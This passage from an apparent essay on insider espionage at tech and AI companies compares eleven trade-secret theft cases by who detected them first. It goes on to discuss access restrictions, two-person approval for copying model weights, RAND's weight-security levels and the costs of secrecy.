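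Apple then searched its records. In one confidential database, Zhang's account had generated 3,390 lines of activity on April 28 and 29, compared with 1,484 from July 2017 to March 2018. Cameras had filmed him entering the project's labs on a Saturday night during his leave and leaving with a large box. The affidavit mentions no alert about this before he resigned.

At a second interview on May 2, Zhang denied having been on the campus. When the investigators said they knew he had been there, he admitted it, and also admitted taking data, two circuit boards and a server. He fetched his wife's laptop, which held the copied data, and Apple kept it. Apple had searched its records before the interview, which gave it an advantage that Google's investigator lacked when questioning Linwei Ding.

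Apple could not stop Zhang from leaving the country, but the FBI could. On July 7, agents learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to China for that day, and they arrested him at San Jose airport after he passed through security, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018). He pleaded guilty in 2022 (Fortune, 2022).

The second engineer, Jizhong Chen, came to Apple's attention because a colleague saw him taking photographs in a secure work area on January 11, 2019. Bloomberg reported that he was using a wide-angle lens. The colleague told Apple, which began an investigation, and Chen let its security staff search his personal computer, according to NBC Bay Area's *Another Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Vehicle Trade Secrets*. Prosecutors said he admitted copying about 2,000 files to a personal drive. He had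 not told Apple that he had applied to a Chinese self-driving car company, and he was planning to visit his sick father in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Second Apple worker charged with stealing robocar data for Chinese firm* (2019).

Prosecutors charged both men with stealing trade secrets, not with spying for China.

### Eleven cases compared

The table below also includes Xiaoqing Zheng, who worked on turbine seals at General Electric. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) recounts that GE's security staff learned in 2014 that he had copied 19,020 files to a thumb drive. He kept his job, and in 2015 he set up an aircraft-parts company in China. GE did not tell him this was unacceptable. In 2018 he hid GE files inside another file and emailed them to himself. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiring to commit economic espionage.

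| Case | Who noticed first | First evidence | Time since the conduct began | Did a state direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Ali Alzabarah (2015) | US intelligence agencies, reportedly | Contacts with a Saudi official | Up to seven months | Alleged |
| GE, Xiaoqing Zheng (2014–2018) | Company | Files copied to a thumb drive | Unclear | No handler known |
| GE Aviation, Yanjun Xu (2017–2018) | FBI | An engineer's trip to China | Up to eight months | Yes, proved in court |
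| Apple, Xiaolang Zhang (2018) | Company | An evasive resignation | Two days after the main downloads began | No sign of it |
| Apple, Jizhong Chen (2019) | Company | A colleague saw him taking photographs | Same day for the photographs; unclear for the files | No sign of it |
| Tesla, Egor Kriuchkov (2020) | Company | An employee reported a bribe | Soon after the offer | Not alleged |
| Google, Linwei Ding (2022–2023) | Company | An upload, then news of a conference in Beijing | About 19 months for the main theft | Not proved |
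| KnowBe4, North Korean hire (2024) | Company | Malware loading on a new laptop | Soon after the laptop arrived | Yes, mainly to earn money |
| TSMC, 2-nanometre process (2025) | Company | Unauthorised activity found in routine monitoring | Unclear | Not alleged |
| Nvidia, Alice Huang (2023–2026) | US intelligence agencies, reportedly | Surveillance of her | Up to about two years | Alleged; China denies it |
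| OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan (2026) | Company | A hidden recorder found in a sweep | Two days for the recorder; up to a month for other alleged recordings | Saudi backing alleged, not charged |

Companies were the first to notice eight of the 11 cases, and governments were the first to notice the other three. All three government cases began with a foreign contact. Six of the eight company cases began with copying, photography, malware or a hidden device. The other two began with a supervisor's doubts about Zhang and a Tesla employee's report of a bribe. So nine of the 11 cases fit the expected pattern. Tesla is the clearest exception, because it learned of the approach without the government's help.

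People were at least as useful as automated alerts. Zhang's supervisor, Chen's colleague, Tesla's employee and the team that swept OpenAI's conference room made half of the companies' discoveries.

A state directed or allegedly directed four of the 11 cases, counting KnowBe4 but not OpenAI. The government noticed three of those four, and companies noticed all of the other seven. If the government's three discoveries were randomly distributed among the 11 cases, the chance of all three involving a state would be only 2.4% (4 in 165).

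The OpenAI case could weaken that result. Prosecutors alleged in October that Alfozan had Saudi support (Deccan Chronicle, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026). On November 25 they asked a court to return him to custody, partly because of his extensive communications with Saudi officials (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). If they prove that Saudi Arabia directed him, the figure rises to about 6% (10 in 165). Neither figure is a proper statistical test, because the 11 cases are not a random sample.

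The reasoning is also partly circular, because the best evidence that a state directed someone usually comes from an agency that saw the relationship. If Chinese intelligence had secretly recruited Zhang and no agency had been watching, his row in the table would look the same.

Even a full trial may not settle who was behind a theft. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of espionage and of stealing trade secrets. In August, a judge acquitted him of the espionage charges but upheld the trade secrets conviction. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that the evidence did not prove he had deliberately colluded with the Chinese government.

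Two older cases in Tromblay's report do not fit the pattern. In 2013, American customs officers caught a physical theft when they found rice seeds from Ventria, a biotechnology company, in a Chinese delegation's luggage. Avago, a maker of wireless components, learned of a theft when a manager visited a former employee's laboratory in Tianjin and recognised the company's technology.

### Cases that never become public

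The table can't include spies who were never caught. Tromblay describes how Mo Hailong, an employee of a Chinese seed company, turned up at Iowa fields where American companies were secretly testing new corn. The FBI suspected that several insiders at those companies had told him where to look. Mo pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to steal trade secrets, but no one ever identified the suspected insiders.

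Some counterintelligence successes by companies and governments stay hidden from the public. A company that catches an engineer copying files may recover the files and dismiss the engineer quietly, because a trial would publicise the loss. A government agency that discovers a spy may keep the discovery classified or leave the spy in place.

This can badly distort the public record. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that foreign services run 30 operations against AI companies, and 30 employees steal secrets on their own initiative. Companies catch 15 of the self-motivated employees and three of the foreign operations, and five of those employee cases and one of those operations become public. Agencies catch nine other foreign operations, and three become public. Nobody notices the remaining 33 cases. The public sees nine of the 60, six caught by companies and three by agencies.

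Even if the agencies caught all 27 operations that the companies missed, but still revealed only three, the public would see the same nine cases. So the table suggests which evidence tends to come first in known cases, but it cannot show what share of spies companies or agencies catch.

The table also provides little evidence about the theft of model weights, which may be the kind of theft AI companies fear most, because none of the 11 cases is a known example.

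### The two threats, stage by stage

| Stage | Self-motivated insider | Tasked operation | Who is more likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to steal | The employee wants money, status or revenge | A foreign service chooses someone with useful access | A manager may see the grievance; an agency may learn of the target |
| Making contacts | Applies for jobs, seeks investors or founds a company | Meets an officer or intermediary, often under a false name | The company can search public records; an agency can watch the officer |
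| Collecting secrets | Often copies a lot before resigning | May take a little at a time, or nothing but memories | The company can see bulk copying; both may miss memorised secrets |
| Getting them out | Uses a private account, a USB drive or a personal laptop | May use a phone from the handler or a meeting abroad | The company can see uploads; an agency may see the meeting |
| Afterwards | Usually leaves for a new job | May stay and wait for the next request | The company can review a departure; an agency may see new instructions |

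A self-motivated insider has no handler whose messages an agency could intercept, so stopping one depends mostly on the company's own controls. Zhang and Ding both downloaded files shortly before they resigned. A company can review the last month of activity for everyone with sensitive access who resigns, which avoids singling out people who are moving to China.

A company can also look for employees' outside businesses. Zheng's company in China appeared on public websites, and GE later learned from those sites that he was doing similar work for Chinese organisations.

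In a tasked operation, much of the evidence may be abroad, as Xu's phones were. But an agency needs a reason to watch someone. Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, reports that US officials were already investigating whether Alice Huang had helped send Nvidia chips to China. Surveillance of her then revealed her close association with Jensen Huang, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target Of China Spy Plot* (2026). Without the chip investigation, officials might have missed the relationship.

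A spy may also avoid the systems that a company monitors. Tromblay recounts that Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, photographed secrets on her computer screen to get around the company's security measures. An AI researcher may not need a camera, because telling someone over dinner that "we tried that for three months and it failed" could save a rival laboratory millions of dollars.

Tromblay also describes a case in which a spy could see the company's investigation. Officers from China's Ministry of State Security gave malware to an employee in a French aerospace firm's Suzhou office, who put it on the firm's computers with a USB drive. The ministry also recruited the office's IT and security manager, who told it about the firm's investigation of the break-in. A company should therefore keep investigation files away from most of its IT staff and have someone outside the security team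 review who opens them.

Some insiders start spying on their own and take instructions later. Dongfan "Greg" Chung, an aerospace engineer at Rockwell and later Boeing, wrote to a Chinese institute in 1979 to offer his help. Chinese aerospace organisations then sent him requests for years, and one official suggested cover stories for his travel. In 2006 the FBI found more than 250,000 pages of documents from his employers and other defence contractors in and under his house. When Chung wrote the first letter, he had no handler for an agency to watch, though an agency might have intercepted the later requests.

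### Limiting what one person can take

A company that cannot spot every spy can still limit how much each one steals. Apple tried to do this by restricting access to its car project. About 5,000 of its 135,000 employees could receive information about the project, and about 2,700 could open at least one of its main databases, according to Proudfoot. A colleague had to sponsor each new person and give a business reason, and an administrator had to approve the request. Only 1,200 people could enter the main building, 9to5Mac reported.

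These rules kept 98% of Apple's staff out of the databases, but Zhang had access because he needed the files for his job. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could steal the files, but it gives little protection against someone authorized to use them.

OpenAI uses a similar system called "tenting", in which employees receive information only about projects they have been admitted to. It applied the system to its o1 model in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive labs, blocked internal systems from accessing the internet by default and disconnected some completely. Constantin reported in November 2026 that its offices now have turnstiles and "tented spaces", with separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's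 closed building for its Superintelligence Lab serves the same purpose.

Physical restrictions work only if they cover the right rooms, and Alfozan got into OpenAI's executive conference room. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to put more recorders elsewhere in the building (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). A company can lock such rooms between meetings and search them at irregular times. In the few rooms where staff handle model weights, it can ban phones and cover unused USB ports.

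The most useful control on model weights is probably to require two people to approve every copy. Suppose one employee in 1,000 secretly works for a foreign service. If 400 people can each copy the weights alone, there is about a 33% chance that at least one is a spy. With 12 people, the chance falls to about 1.2%. If two of those 12 must approve every copy, a theft would require at least two spies among them, and the chance of that is about one in 15,000.

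In practice, requiring a second person's approval would give weaker protection, because a foreign service that has recruited one of the 12 people may use that person to recruit another, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. The second person should therefore see what is being copied, where it is going and why. No one should be able to switch off the approval rule on their own.

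Dividing knowledge among staff is harder. One team can choose the training data while another writes the training code, so neither knows the full method. But senior researchers need to understand how the parts fit together, and they are obvious targets for recruitment.

AI tools can also undo the division of information between teams. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that companies are recording their employees' know-how digitally so that AI systems can use it. Thieves can then copy knowledge that used to exist only in engineers' heads. If an internal AI assistant can read every team's notes, a spy can get that information just by asking it the right questions. The assistant should be able to open only the files its user can open.

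### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government. The scale has five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Approximate budget of the attack |
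|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended storing the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running an insider-risk programme. It judged that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. A company cannot easily learn the most secret methods of foreign intelligence services or test its defences against them without that help.

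The scale is less useful for counterintelligence as a whole because it covers only the weights. A company could reach level 5 and still lose its training methods to a researcher who remembers them. The scale also places insiders at level 3, but a state that can mount a level 5 attack can recruit insiders too.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its most capable model, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limit works because weights are very large files. If they take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost 12 days to send them out. The limit would not stop someone from sending out a two-page summary of how the company trained the model. Anthropic also said these measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

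An April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, an advisory firm, was more pessimistic about the industry. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) says the report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could shut down a data centre, and a way to work out a small model's design from its hardware's power use. That method may not work on the much larger models that leading companies run. Gladstone also judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, possibly including model weights, but no public case confirms this.

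In April 2026, Lohn argued that states had gained new reasons to steal AI models. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The company also held a list of thousands of unfixed software flaws that the model had found, which would be valuable to hackers.

Arnold and Lohn both want the government to require better security. For the riskiest models, Arnold wants government-audited data centres and staff with federal vetting and clearances. Lohn proposes more intelligence sharing and mandatory cybersecurity standards for large developers, similar to those for pipelines and railways. Neither shows which of RAND's security levels any company has reached.

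Arnold's and Lohn's proposals could also conflict over staff. Security clearances are almost always limited to US citizens, so Arnold's plan would exclude many of the researchers that AI companies now employ. Lohn wants the United States to attract and keep foreign researchers, partly to draw talent away from China. The conflict would be smaller if only the few people who can copy the weights or change the security controls needed clearances, though some of the best engineers for those jobs may be foreigners.

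### The cost in speed and openness

Tenting made it harder for OpenAI's teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Access later became more precise. Teams that cannot see each other's results may also repeat each other's failed experiments, and a safety researcher outside the project may not learn of a problem in time to help.

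If engineers copy weights 60 times a day and each two-person approval takes ten minutes, reviewers spend ten hours a day on approvals. The company can reduce that time by making fewer copies, which also makes the weights safer.

Secrecy also causes problems outside the company. Researchers who publish less get less criticism of their methods, and some may prefer to work elsewhere. Public research gives employees something they can safely discuss at conferences. If almost everything is secret, they are more likely to break the rules in ordinary conversation, and the security team will struggle to tell a careless remark from a deliberate leak.

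A company can limit these drawbacks by giving each restriction an end date. A new chip design may need protection for years, but a model's release date no longer needs it after the model is out.
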